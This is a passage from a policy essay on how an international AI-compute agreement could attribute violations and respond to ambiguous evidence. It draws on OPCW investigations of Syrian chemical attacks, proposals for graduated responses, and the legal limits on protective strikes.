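For the Kafr Zeita report, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, according to the OPCW (2026). It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital, injuring 35 named people. The team cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, and Syria did not cooperate with it until President Bashar al-Assad fled the country in December 2024 and the new authorities gave it full access.

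The OPCW also limits the team to establishing which people, groups or governments were involved. Member states decide whether Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, and courts decide whether anyone is guilty of a crime.

Assad's government rejected the findings and called the Saraqib report "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Yet the government had used the same system when that suited its interests, reporting a chemical attack by Islamic State on a rival group in 2017. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the OPCW found "no reasonable grounds" to conclude that chemicals had been involved.

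The findings had some effect. Nine days after the Saraqib report, the OPCW's member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. But the OPCW's staff could not impose penalties themselves. When they reported that the Douma attack had killed 43 named people, the director-general said it was up to the international community to act, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

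Later discoveries make the denials harder to believe. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* quotes the new government's ambassador on the importance of taking accountability for the stockpiles. A hidden stockpile shows that the old government's declarations were incomplete, although it does not prove who carried out a particular attack.

Syria was an easier case than a dispersed training run in two respects. An air force is an organ of the state, so once investigators had identified the helicopter, legal attribution followed almost automatically. In the running case, identifying the private developer would still leave every government's role open. The sarin also carried a chemical clue. Investigators had identified an additive called hexamine in the government's sarin, according to the SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. A training run may have no such signature,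 because developers everywhere use much of the same software.

### What to do when the evidence is ambiguous

Research on AI verification covers catching violations in much more depth than responding to them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification and enforcement methods, stops at detection and does not specify a response.

Baker and colleagues propose five responses to inconclusive findings. The mildest is to ask for clarification, because many anomalies have innocent causes. Ideally, the request would go through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If that fails, the verifier can open a focused investigation, for example by interviewing more staff or rerunning a larger sample of the computing jobs. The extra burden gives operators a reason to keep careful records.

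The verifier could then ask for more intrusive checks. A test of a declared job might normally reveal only whether the job complied, but the two sides could agree to let it reveal more, or to let more people read the developer's declarations. At the extreme, inspectors would read the code itself, which would sacrifice its confidentiality.

The fourth response is a precautionary pause, which Baker and colleagues reserve for extreme cases. They note that a pause gives assurance only about declared clusters. In the running case, a developer with a second, hidden cluster could continue training there.

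The last response is a partial penalty, or one that applies only with some probability. It is meant for a state that commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. This makes some statistical sense, because an honest operator with a one-in-ten chance of an unexplained fault in any month would have faults in three given months in a row only one time in a thousand.

Partial penalties fit badly with the law on countermeasures, however. A state is either responsible for a breach or it is not, and a 40% chance of responsibility does not justify 40% of a countermeasure. The parties would have to write these penalties into the treaty. For instance, the treaty could require more frequent inspections after three unexplained faults, which would be a mild burden on an innocent state.

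Refusing an inspection should count against a state more directly. Nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state does not cooperate, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could also make the refusal itself a breach. A refusal is easier to prove than a secret order. If the host in the running case kept inspectors out past the 24-hour deadline, other states could hold it responsible for that delay without knowing what the chips had computed.

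### Protective actions on "credible evidence"

The MIRI draft's protective actions are the clearest example of acting before anyone has established who is responsible. The companion draft in If Anyone Builds It lists milder steps that should normally come first, including trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. In an emergency, a party may skip these steps and resort to sabotage or a military strike.

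The draft's only standard of proof is "credible evidence", which it does not define. This seems to be a lower standard than reasonable grounds, since a single satellite image or a defector's story could be credible without being reliable enough to support a finding. In the running case, a credible tip might turn out to describe an approved medical project in the same building.

A party that takes protective action must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The statement need not include evidence or name a responsible state. The other parties promise not to retaliate. If the Executive Council later finds that the action was unnecessary or badly targeted, it can reprimand the attacker or call for sanctions, but it cannot reverse the damage from a missile strike.

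The legal basis for force is also weak. Countermeasures may not include force, so the draft relies on the right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. Lawyers dispute whether a state can consent in advance, by signing the agreement, to an attack that it opposes when it comes. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and states outside the agreement have not consented at all.

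The drafters would reply that a rule written for armies is no guide to a technology they believe could kill everyone. If they are right about the danger, waiting for conclusive proof could be fatal. But the argument is much stronger for a huge secret project than for a run of 2 × 10^24 operations that the host is willing to switch off. The parties could limit the risk by requiring reasonable grounds for any use of force and a confidential report of the evidence to the council before the strike.

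### A standing body or each state for itself

Individual governments can act faster than any international body, and they are sometimes right about who was responsible. The United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A week after the Douma attack, American, British and French forces struck Syria before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for both attacks, though for Douma this took almost five years. Their findings did not settle whether the strikes were legal.

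The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 over stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that nobody ever found. A government judging a rival's AI program could make the same mistake, because it would have similar reasons to believe the worst and its own developers would benefit if the rival had to stop.

A standing attribution body would reduce this bias without removing it. The OPCW's team included staff from all five regional groups, and an AI body could do the same. It should exist before the first accusation, because member states spent years arguing about whether to create an investigation in the Syrian case. The accused state should have no vote on whether an inquiry continues. That rule would be difficult to apply under the MIRI draft, where the United States and China decide by consensus, but the companion draft's majority votes would allow it.

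The body would have to work much faster than the OPCW's team. It could publish a preliminary finding within perhaps ten days, limited to the run's size and location and the customer's name. Findings about governments could follow months later, once investigators had the contracts and witnesses. The parties could then match their response to the strength of the evidence. They could require a pause on reasonable suspicion and impose trade penalties on reasonable grounds. Compensation would be due only after a court or arbitrators had reached the level of certainty that the charge required.

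Intelligence is the hardest evidence for such a body to use. Suppose an agency has recorded a minister ordering the run. If the agency releases the recording, the ministry will change its phones and look for the informant, but otherwise other governments have to take the agency's word. Baker and colleagues recognize that third parties find intelligence harder to check than other evidence. The countries with the largest intelligence agencies are also the most likely to accuse each other.

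The companion draft offers governments a confidential channel to the verifier, which helps when secret intelligence points to something inspectors can check. A tip that the order went through a particular bank account could lead them to the account while the recording behind the tip stayed secret. The body should not base a finding on evidence the accused state has no chance to answer. A body that relied on tips would also hear more about the countries the large intelligence agencies watch than about the agencies' own countries, so it would need to choose some targets at random.

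Governments would keep the right to judge for themselves who was responsible. After a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Britain blamed Russia within days and expelled 23 diplomats. The OPCW later confirmed the chemical's identity but not its origin. Britain privately shared some of its intelligence with allies, and more than 20 countries also expelled Russian diplomats. None of these governments had to prove Russia's responsibility in court, because expelling diplomats is lawful whether or not Russia was responsible.
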